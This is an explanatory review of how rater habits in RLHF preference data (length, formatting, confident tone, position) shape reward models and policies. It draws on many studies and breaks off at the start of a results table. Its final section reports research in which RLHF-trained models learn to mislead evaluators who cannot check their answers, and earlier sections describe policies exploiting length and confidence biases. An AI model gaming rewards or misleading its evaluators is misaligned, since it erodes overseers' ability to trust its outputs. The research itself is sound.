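# Rater artifacts in human preference data and the learning of human values

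## What does a preference comparison record, and how does a model learn from it?

Developers train chatbots in part on people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to sleep better. One answer is a single sentence of advice to keep a regular bedtime, avoid caffeine late in the day, and make the bedroom quiet and dark. The other gives the same advice as bullet points under a heading, with a line of padding on each. Both are accurate and contain the same useful information. A rater, whose task is to compare them, picks the one with the bullet points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), Lambert's online textbook, uses a similar pair to show how far the format of answers can differ.

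A preference comparison records a prompt, two answers and which answer the rater chose, but not the reason for the choice. The rater may have found the chosen answer easier to follow, taken its length as a sign of effort, or glanced at both answers for ten seconds and liked the look of one.

Developers collect large numbers of preference comparisons in the hope that a model will learn from them what people value. Some researchers also hope that human values are a natural abstraction, a concept many different learners would arrive at, so that a capable model could find them even in flawed data. How much of what a model learns from these comparisons concerns what people value, and how much concerns the raters' habits? Where the two are mixed, can developers separate them, or would a capable learner do so unaided?

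### Collecting the choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn such choices into behaviour. Developers start with a language model they have already trained to answer questions, using example answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. People give feedback on the model's answers, developers train a second model to imitate that feedback, and they then train the first model to score well with the second. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, developers now also train the model to pass the check. Preference training covers what no program can check, which the RLHF Book describes as largely style and hard-to-quantify taste.

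*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a fairly typical collection process, used for a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. The vendor, Scale AI, sent each pair of answers to between three and five raters, who chose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the reverse. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie. Other projects use five or eight grades. Lambert notes that projects commonly reduce the grade to a single bit before training, which records only which answer won.

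Raters work partly from detailed instructions that the buyer and the vendor agree on and outsiders seldom see. A small contract of about $500,000 may run for six weeks, with much of the early data thrown out. Casper and colleagues point out that vendors often pay raters per example, which gives raters a reason to hurry. The rater chose the winning answer over the one beside it, but both may have been wrong.

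### From choices to a score

Developers next fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have the same score, the formula predicts that each will win half the time. If their scores differ by 0.8, it predicts that the higher-scoring answer will win 69% of the time, and a gap of 2 raises this to 88%.

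For each comparison, the reward model incurs a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small if it scored the chosen answer well above the rejected one and large if it scored them the wrong way round. Training adjusts the model until the average loss stops falling. Suppose raters see many pairs like the sleep pair and pick the longer answer 69 times in 100. The average loss is then lowest when the longer answer's score exceeds the shorter one's by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.69/0.31), which is 0.8. The loss depends only on this gap in scores, so it is the same whether raters chose the longer answers for better advice or for more words.

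The formula also treats a rater's hesitation the same as disagreement between raters. If every rater chooses lists 69% of the time, or if 69% of raters always choose lists and the rest never do, the pooled data look the same and the reward model learns the same reward difference of 0.8.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between the scores it gives to answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every answer's score changes no prediction, so a high score does not show that an answer is good in any absolute sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) is blunter, treating reward models as targets for optimisation rather than accurate representations of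 human values.

### From a score to a habit

The last step trains the policy, the model that writes the answers. If it maximised the score alone, it would drift towards whatever strange text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from its starting point, and the policy maximises

average r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, and π_ref(y) is the same probability under the reference model, the one it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie, and β sets the price of that distance. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can bring no gain. So r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer, and solving for π gives the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference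 Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose that 100 extra words add 0.4 to an answer's score (an invented figure; measured effects vary). An answer that is 200 words longer and otherwise equally good then scores 0.8 higher and wins 69% of comparisons, which is odds of about 2.2 to 1. If the reference model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, the trained policy's odds of writing the longer one are exp(0.8/0.1), or about 2,981 to 1. Raters preferred the longer answer 69% of the time, but the trained policy writes it 99.97% of the time.

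Dividing by β raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, here the tenth power, so the result depends heavily on that one setting:

| β | How often raters pick the longer answer | How often the trained policy writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 99.97% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) work out the general case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The policy reproduces the raters' proportions only if β is 1 and the reference model has no leaning of its own. With no penalty, a 51% majority among raters becomes a policy that gives the favoured answer every time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related effect in small-scale experiments with eight random base models and β set to 0.02. The trained policies produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time on average, but the variety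 (entropy) of those outputs collapsed towards zero.

The worked example favours the long answer by assuming that both answers start out equally likely. Xiao and colleagues note that the probability of any particular text falls roughly exponentially with its length, because a model multiplies one probability per token (a word or part of a word). This puts long answers at less of a disadvantage than it seems to, because there are vastly more of them than short ones and the formula multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. The result therefore depends on how often the reference model writes any long answer. If it did so only once in 100 times, the trained policy in the example would still do so about 97% of the time. Real training also stops short of the optimum, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

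The amplification comes from the training objective, which developers can change. Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for variety. In theory, the best policy then writes the longer answer 69% of the time, as often as raters choose it, so the preference for length remains but is not amplified. In practice, their method keeps the old penalty for unlikely texts. On the language model Llama-2-7B, it reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 on a divergence measure they devised.

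Skipping the reward model does not help either. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the best policy so that β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) replaces the score, then fit the policy directly to the comparisons. This method is simpler and takes less compute, and many developers use it. But it aims at the same optimum, so the policy still learns the raters' preference for bullet points.

### Values, raters and the answers on show

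Casper and colleagues write the usual model of feedback as a function of the human, the examples and random noise. The noise is fairly harmless because careless choices in both directions cancel out as the data grow. A bias that raters share does not cancel out. If raters mistake length for effort, for example, collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of that bias more precise but does not remove it.

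A rater artifact is a regularity in the choices that comes from how these raters judge rather than from what people value in an answer. Rater artifacts are hard to identify because what people value also produces regularities, and so does the selection of answers that raters saw. Any of the three could explain why bullet points win. A list that is easy to scan may really be more useful to people who want to sleep better. Raters in a hurry may judge by appearance. Or the model that wrote the pairs may have used lists mostly in answers with more content, in which case the lists won on content and a reward model could mistakenly learn to score the bullets themselves highly. Only the second explanation involves a rater artifact, but the dataset would look much the same under all three.

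To separate rater artifacts from what raters value, researchers have to vary one thing and hold the rest constant, for example by showing the same content in two formats or giving raters more time with the same pair. Without that, even a simple pattern is hard to interpret. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Few people would value an answer because it came second. If the order was random, the gap comes from how the raters read; if it was not, the second answers may have been better. The scores in the original HelpSteer2 dataset also favor the second answer, 39.3% to 33.9%, and fit either explanation.

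Raters' leanings are now well enough known to appear in textbooks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may prefer a longer answer because it appears more helpful, or reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. According to Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the interface.

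Some quirks of a reward model come from sources other than the comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank text from the language model they were built from slightly higher than other reward models do. This bias remained after the paper separated the models by training data, so raters cannot fully explain it.

### The same problem in earlier datasets

Language researchers met this problem before chatbots. For SNLI, a dataset from 2015, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true, and one that had to be false. Models were then given the original sentence and one of the three, and had to name the relation between them. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the sentences the workers wrote. Without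 the original sentence, it should have done no better than guessing, or about a third correct. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, and about 53% of MultiNLI, a more varied successor.

The workers had taken shortcuts. They wrote false sentences using "nobody" or "never", and merely possible ones by adding a purpose or a reason, which made them longer. Models had learned the same cues. One of the best scored 86.5% on SNLI overall but 72.7% on the examples that the simple classifier got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues add that the artifacts don't make any single example incorrect, which also applies to preference data. The problem is in the distribution, so nobody could find it by checking labels one at a time.

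Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models were learning patterns specific to individual workers (*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*). On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by 84 workers, adding the writer's identity to the model's input raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. Accuracy fell by up to 23 points on questions from workers who were not in the training data. Adding a few of a new worker's questions to the training data recovered 10 to 20 points, so the drop was not simply due to harder questions. These effects were small on MultiNLI, which has 380 workers and some 400,000 examples.

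Those workers wrote the text themselves, so it carried their style. A preference rater only chooses between texts that a model wrote, so a model can learn from a rater pool only through patterns in which texts win. The older artifacts don't require human authors either, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found them in inference data that language models had written. Researchers are still working on training methods that reduce their effect, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

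### Human labels and AI labels

In many preference comparisons, an AI judge (a language model instructed to compare two answers) makes the choice instead of a human rater. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, says that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI comparison costs less than a cent, and reports that AI feedback has become the default. The leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage, and nobody outside them knows the mix of human and AI data that goes into the latest models.

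Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates that human labels are "high-noise, low-bias" and AI labels are "low-noise, high-bias". The claim about AI labels is safer, because AI judges are consistent, so any bias they have enters the data with little noise, and they tend to favour their own writing. Human raters choose hurriedly between texts on a screen, so their labels are at best low-bias compared with AI labels.

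Academic groups can rarely afford human comparisons in bulk, so much published work on preference data rests on AI labels. UltraFeedback, the dataset that set off the wave of work on direct preference optimisation, was labelled by AI. When AI-labelled data favours long answers, it shows the AI judge's preference, which may have come from human raters during the judge's own training or from another source. Only human comparisons can settle which, and few public datasets contain them. Lambert names Nvidia's HelpSteer series as the largest recent ones that developers have released alongside their models.

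## How strongly do length and formatting shape human choices and the models trained on them?

A crude measure of length preference is how often the longer of two answers wins. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports this rate for three public datasets. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, which holds 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6% of the time in Stack, which holds 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question sites, with winners decided by upvotes. The rate was 63.1% in RLCD, but people didn't choose the winners in that dataset. Its creators prompted a language model for a good answer and a deliberately bad one, and recorded the good one as the winner.

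So the human choices favoured longer answers by about six to ten points over an even split. That is modest, but a five-word difference counts the same as a five-hundred-word one in these figures. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) breaks votes down by the size of the gap in length. The votes come from the company's chat application, which occasionally asks users to choose between answers from two unnamed models. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The two figures don't add up to 100% because users could also call a tie.

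### Style and rank on Chatbot Arena

Win rates like these leave an obvious alternative open, which is that better models write longer answers. The best-known attempt to allow for this comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model a single strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds a term for style:

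P(A over B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ · z)

Here z lists the differences between the two answers in length, measured in tokens, and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. The last three are written in Markdown, which chat interfaces display as formatted text. The weights γ measure how much each feature affects the vote after accounting for the strengths of the two models. LMSYS divided each difference by the total for both answers, so that 40 tokens against 20 counts for far more than 520 against 500, and then normalised the results to make the weights comparable.

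| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual with this kind of normalisation, an answer one unit longer than its rival wins 56% of votes between equally strong models. An answer with one unit more of lists wins less than 51%. Leaving length out of the formula, as in the second row, makes the weight on lists more than three times as large, which is why earlier observers could easily have thought formatting mattered more. Long answers tend to contain lists, so most of the apparent preference for bullet points in these votes was a preference for length, or for something correlated with length.

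A 56% win rate is a small advantage, but many models were so closely matched that small differences in style were enough to reorder them. Five of the models that LMSYS listed shared sixth place before the correction and held fourth, sixth, ninth, eleventh and eighteenth place after it. The two that fell furthest were small, cheap models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini (to eleventh) and xAI's Grok-2-mini (to eighteenth). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth, and on a subset of harder prompts from fourteenth to seventh. OpenAI's leading model stayed first overall.

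Scale AI found similar shifts a year later with newer models. When it controlled for length alone, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to tenth. When it controlled for Markdown alone, OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth, because o3 often returned plain text where its rivals returned formatted text. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users read the delay as a sign of careful thinking, but adds that something else about the slower answers may explain the result.

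That caution applies to the whole method. The formula gives each model a single strength, so it accounts for which model wrote an answer but not for how good that answer is. Suppose a model that usually answers briefly works through its reasoning on one question and wins the vote because the reasoning is useful. The formula attributes some of that win to length. LMSYS gives a similar example, calls the analysis observational, and planned randomised trials to settle the question.

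The site has since become a company, took its present name, Arena, in January 2026, and still corrects for style. Its *FAQ* describes style control as an extension of its rating formula, and it publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the correction. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard returned to the formula without style control by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently in search. The wording implies that the corrected ranking was the default elsewhere. The effects of style seem to last in ordinary chat, where LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the style weights as fairly stable up to July 2025.

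Arena has also found that factors other than style influence votes. In May 2026 it began to count votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary conversations. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation, and Arena now corrects for both biases. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters favoured the second answer, so the direction of position bias can differ between rater pools.

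### What reward models learned from the skew

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of their three datasets, starting from Llama-7B, which was small even for 2023, and then used each reward model to train a policy. Their results are old, but few studies have traced the effect of length so closely from the data through to the policy.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Human raters | Upvotes | Generated |
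| Longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

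When a reward model trained on WebGPT scored eight answers to the same prompt, the scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. Human raters had picked the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, so a slight preference in the data became a strong pattern in the model.

The correlation between a reward model's scores and length measures how consistently the scores follow length, not how much they change with it. A rater may choose an answer for its accuracy in one pair, its sources in the next and its tone in a third. Those reasons are hard for a small model to predict, but length is easy to detect and helps a little in every pair. A model that learns little besides length will give scores that differ only slightly, but the differences will follow length closely, and a policy trained on those scores can still amplify them.

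Singhal and colleagues found evidence for this account by tracking individual comparisons through training. On most pairs, the reward model continued to give the two answers nearly equal scores. The pairs it got right by a wide margin were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won, and the pairs it got wrong by a wide margin were overwhelmingly ones in which the label favoured the shorter answer. When they dropped comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length, accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. The smaller dataset may explain some of the fall, but the WebGPT reward model seems to have learned little besides length. On Stack, accuracy was still 61.9% after the same balancing, so that model had learned more than length.

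### What the policies did with the reward

The policies then wrote longer answers, and the average length on WebGPT more than doubled. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared answers from before and after training within each band. If training had improved answers in other ways, scores should have risen within the bands. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, which is the 2% shown in the table.

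The 2% figure for WebGPT is shaky because the trained policy wrote so much more that few of its answers fell into the same length bands as the old ones. Tripling the penalty for moving away from the starting model increased the overlap and raised the figure to 15%, but length still accounted for most of the gain. On Stack, more than half of the gain came from something other than length, perhaps because answers were already close to the maximum length.

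The most cited experiment in the paper replaced the learned reward with one that knew nothing about content:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

The length-only reward is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens (156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD) and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. Policies trained on it beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward. On WebGPT, the win rate was 56% with the length-only reward and 58% with the learned one. On the other two datasets, it was one percentage point higher with the length-only reward.

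RLHF appears to have done more than make the models' answers longer, and the judges were not just rewarding length. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length-only reward wrote 118 tokens on average. When Singhal and colleagues instead took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the average was 141 tokens, but these answers won only 48% of the time. They suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out easy ways to add words, such as repetition, and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

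Every win rate in the table comes from a simulation in which OpenAI models, in place of human raters, compared answers to 500 prompts. The experiment therefore shows that AI judges could barely distinguish between a reward learned from preferences and a reward for length. Human readers might have seen a difference. *Style Outweighs Substance* later found that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, which is a reason to trust these win rates less. Neither the 55.7% for WebGPT, which comes from human judgments, nor the correlation of 0.72, which describes a reward model trained on human labels, depends on the AI judges.

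The pattern has persisted beyond the models that Singhal and colleagues tested. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) still use the correlation between reward and length, and the wordy policies it produces, as their recurring example of a spurious correlation. They cite it for both RLHF and direct preference optimisation.

### Separating length from content

None of this evidence settles whether raters like length itself or what longer answers contain. Suppose that in half of a dataset's pairs, the longer answer includes something useful that the shorter one lacks, and wins 70% of the time. In the other half, the extra words are padding, and the longer answer wins 40% of the time. Longer answers then win 55% of the time overall, close to the WebGPT figure, even though these raters dislike padding. Raters who slightly favored every longer answer, whatever it contained,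 would produce the same 55%.

Comparing responses with the same content but different lengths can distinguish the two cases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, and showed them to both people and models.

To make each pair, the researchers had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite the answer to increase one feature, for example by telling it to make the answer longer but change nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Only the two rewrites are compared, because a language model asked to lengthen an answer may also smooth its grammar or alter its tone. If only one of the texts had been rewritten, those side effects would look like effects of length. Since both were rewritten, the side effects should largely cancel out.

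The researchers made 100 pairs of responses for each feature. They took the questions for length, structure and jargon from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and for vagueness they used questions about language research. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, scored the responses, and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the two responses in each pair. Three people also voted on each pair, and the majority vote was used as the human judgment.

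| Feature | What the rewrite added | Reward models chose it | Human raters chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | More words for the same content | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | Lists and similar formatting | 89.5% | About as often |
| Jargon | Technical terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | Broad claims in place of specific ones | About 61% | Much less often |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than raters | About 50% |

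Longer answers win most comparisons in WebGPT, in Stack and on the leaderboards, but when the extra words added no content, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. That figure is based on the 89 pairs that produced a clear majority, and it stays below half even with a margin of error of about ten points either way. The padded texts could also be hard to read. In the sample that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes one about "muscular fortification through resistance training". Some raters may have objected to the prose more than to its length.

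The result for structure was the opposite. People chose the formatted version about nine times in ten, and so did the reward models. On Chatbot Arena, the weight for lists almost vanished once LMSYS controlled for length, but the answers there differed in many ways at once, whereas formatting was the main difference raters could notice here. A preference for lists is also not necessarily a mistake. In the paper's appendix, the instruction printed for removing structure is actually the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, since voters clearly saw a difference between the versions.

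### How far models and people disagreed

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The figure was only 12.6% for structure but above 50% for jargon and vagueness. The rates in the table can hide this disagreement. For sycophancy, reward models and people chose the flattering version about equally often, but often in different pairs, so they still disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. The AI judges' problem with sycophancy was clear from the rates, since they chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time.

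The reward models went against the human majority 39.4% of the time, but people disagree with one another too. Based on the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, an individual rater went against the majority about 22% of the time on average. This slightly understates the raters' disagreement, because each rater's own vote helps form the majority. The reward models were therefore closer to a coin toss, at 50%, than to a typical rater. However, the researchers designed each pair to isolate a feature on which they expected models to go wrong, so the same models would probably agree with people more often on ordinary answers.

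The human judgments also came from unusually careful rating. For four of the features, the raters were participants on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and earned about $15 an hour. Each could judge at most three pairs per feature and had to write a reason for every choice. A vendor's rater who is paid per example works under very different conditions and might be more easily impressed by padding. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore reflect the difference between hurried and careful raters. The vagueness votes are weaker evidence, because they were cast by three of the researchers, who knew what was being tested.

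### How much the training data explain

Bharadwaj and colleagues next looked for the source of these habits in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two answers was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. They describe these as human choices, but Skywork pools several datasets, and language models helped build some of them.

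Answers with jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training data, but people chose them only 20.9% of the time in controlled pairs where jargon was the main difference. This is probably because technical terms often appear in answers that are more expert in other ways. A reward model trained only on the ordinary comparisons may therefore learn to score jargon somewhat higher, even if no rater ever liked it. Jargon would then be a spurious feature but not a rater artifact, because the correlation would come from which answers were compared rather than how raters judged them.

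Length is harder to explain this way. The researchers correlated each feature with the choices in the training sample and with those of the people who judged the controlled pairs. The two correlations were about the same for length, vagueness and sycophancy. Since people mostly rejected the longer version in the controlled pairs, the training sample is unlikely to have contained a strong preference for length. Yet the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time. This tendency may come from comparisons outside the sample, from combinations of features that a simple correlation misses, or from the language models the reward models were built on.

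On Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's. The signs matter more than this ratio because, on average, the models favoured these features while people slightly disfavoured them.

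Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on up to 1,000 additional examples per feature, in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. The retrained models scored the longer version higher about 15 percentage points less often, and the vague version about 30 points less often. New data can therefore change these biases, whatever caused them.

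## Do raters reward confident tone and agreement over accuracy?

Raters often can't tell whether an answer is true. Suppose one answer states flatly that the capital of Palau is Koror, and another says it might be Ngerulmud. A rater who knows nothing about Palau and has two minutes for the pair will probably choose the first because it sounds better informed, though the second is right. Even raters who care only about accuracy may reward confidence when tone is the only evidence they have. Few people want confident wrong answers, so this bias is harder to explain as a matter of taste than a liking for lists.

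Judging answers by their tone can be reasonable. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game about obscure capitals with an AI helper, which opened its answers with phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "maybe it's". Players chose whether to trust each answer or look it up. When the confident phrases came only with right answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time. This figure excludes the lowest-scoring fifth of players, whom the researchers dropped as likely spammers. Tone was also somewhat informative in real models. Across nine models from 2023, 53% of the answers worded with certainty were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones, on questions where guessing would get 25%.

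If sounding sure raises the score, a policy trained on these choices can learn to sound sure whether or not it knows the answer, and its confidence stops being a useful clue. People may be slow to notice. In another version of the game, the helper gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and was reliable after that. Players averaged only 86% in the reliable rounds. When the helper had instead hedged too much early on, they recovered to 98%.

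### Crowdworkers and assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone misleads raters. They first asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group to rate the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

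Crowdworkers also had trouble judging facts separately from a text's other qualities. Some texts, included as an attention check, answered a different prompt from the one shown. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these texts, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A poor overall impression seems to have affected how they judged the facts.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions to respond in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way, to respond authoritatively and persuasively, to use simple language, or to use complex language. A baseline had no added instruction. The models wrote a total of 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each text was.

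Tone might change how many errors a text actually contains, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table shows the share of texts, excluding refusals, in which each group marked a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

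The errors that crowdworkers and researchers marked rank the three styles in opposite orders of accuracy, with the authoritative texts first for crowdworkers and last for researchers. Crowdworkers marked errors about half as often as researchers in the cautious texts, but only about a tenth as often in the authoritative ones. Complex vocabulary had no such effect. Crowdworkers marked errors about as often in complex texts as in simple ones, and researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex texts.

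The crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 per pair, at a median of over £13 an hour, which works out to a median of less than three minutes to check two texts for seven kinds of error.

The researchers' figures also have weaknesses. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five versions, each percentage is based on about 60 texts, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only seven or eight texts. The researchers were also testing a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers' figures, which are based on many more texts, fell as the tone became more assertive, while the researchers' figures rose.

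The hidden instructions changed the content of responses as well as their tone. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% at baseline. When they did answer, they tended to write less and assert fewer facts, which probably explains the lower error rate. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it knew little about it and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater who scored that answer lower would be responding to its content, not just its timid tone.

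Hosking and colleagues' most quoted figure is a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and how highly crowdworkers rated its quality. They say they cannot tell whether assertiveness raises the ratings or good answers simply seem more assertive. Some of the correlation also comes from the wording of the question, because crowdworkers judged how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, and a good answer is usually persuasive. The error marks are better evidence that tone misleads people, because the researchers could check their accuracy independently.

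### Hedges and stated confidence

Reward models seem to have learned a related bias, though it is closer to penalizing doubt than to rewarding certainty. Zhou and colleagues gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of an answer. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings means the plain version would win 99.7% of comparisons.

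This pattern was only faint in the comparisons used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When a hedged text was paired with a confident one, the hedged text won 8% less often. As with length in WebGPT, a slight tendency in the data may have become a strong one in the model. These counts don't show that raters disliked the hedges themselves, since a model may hedge most when it has little useful information to give. Also, at least one of the training sets was synthetic.

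In the trivia game, players trusted plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they trusted "I'm certain". A policy that learns to omit hedges will therefore sound confident to most readers, even without phrases like "I'm certain".

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a cleaner test by keeping each answer the same and changing only the confidence stated with it. They took pairs of better and worse answers from a public benchmark and added a line giving the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They showed reward models each answer twice, once with a random score between 7 and 10 and once with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even when the answer was the worse of its pair.

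Raters may not have taught reward models to prefer high confidence scores. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no such scores, so raters can't have rewarded them directly. The reward models may have generalised from raters' dislike of hedging, or learned to associate confidence with quality from ordinary text before being trained on any comparisons.

Models trained with RLHF or direct preference optimisation also stated higher confidence than their starting versions. The effect on calibration (the match between stated confidence and accuracy) was mixed. When Llama-3-8B answered without reasoning first, standard RLHF reduced the mismatch on four of six question sets, because its accuracy had risen. On Mistral-7B, the mismatch grew slightly on most sets. More recently, Lamparth and colleagues found that a policy became overconfident when they penalised length,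 but not when they used the same training without the penalty.

Training on more human data can reduce how much style raises a reward model's scores. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a reward model, one of which had also been trained on 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The study used GPT-4 to label features of each text and estimated how much each feature added to the score. With the extra training, the contribution of eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, while that of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. The model remained somewhat sensitive to tone, and rewriting texts to sound more positive often reduced its agreement with human choices.

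### Training against people who cannot check

If raters judge an answer by how it sounds when they can't check it, training on their judgments could raise approval without improving the answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

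The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

| | Questions, Arena votes | Questions, task judgments | Programming |
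|---|---|---|---|
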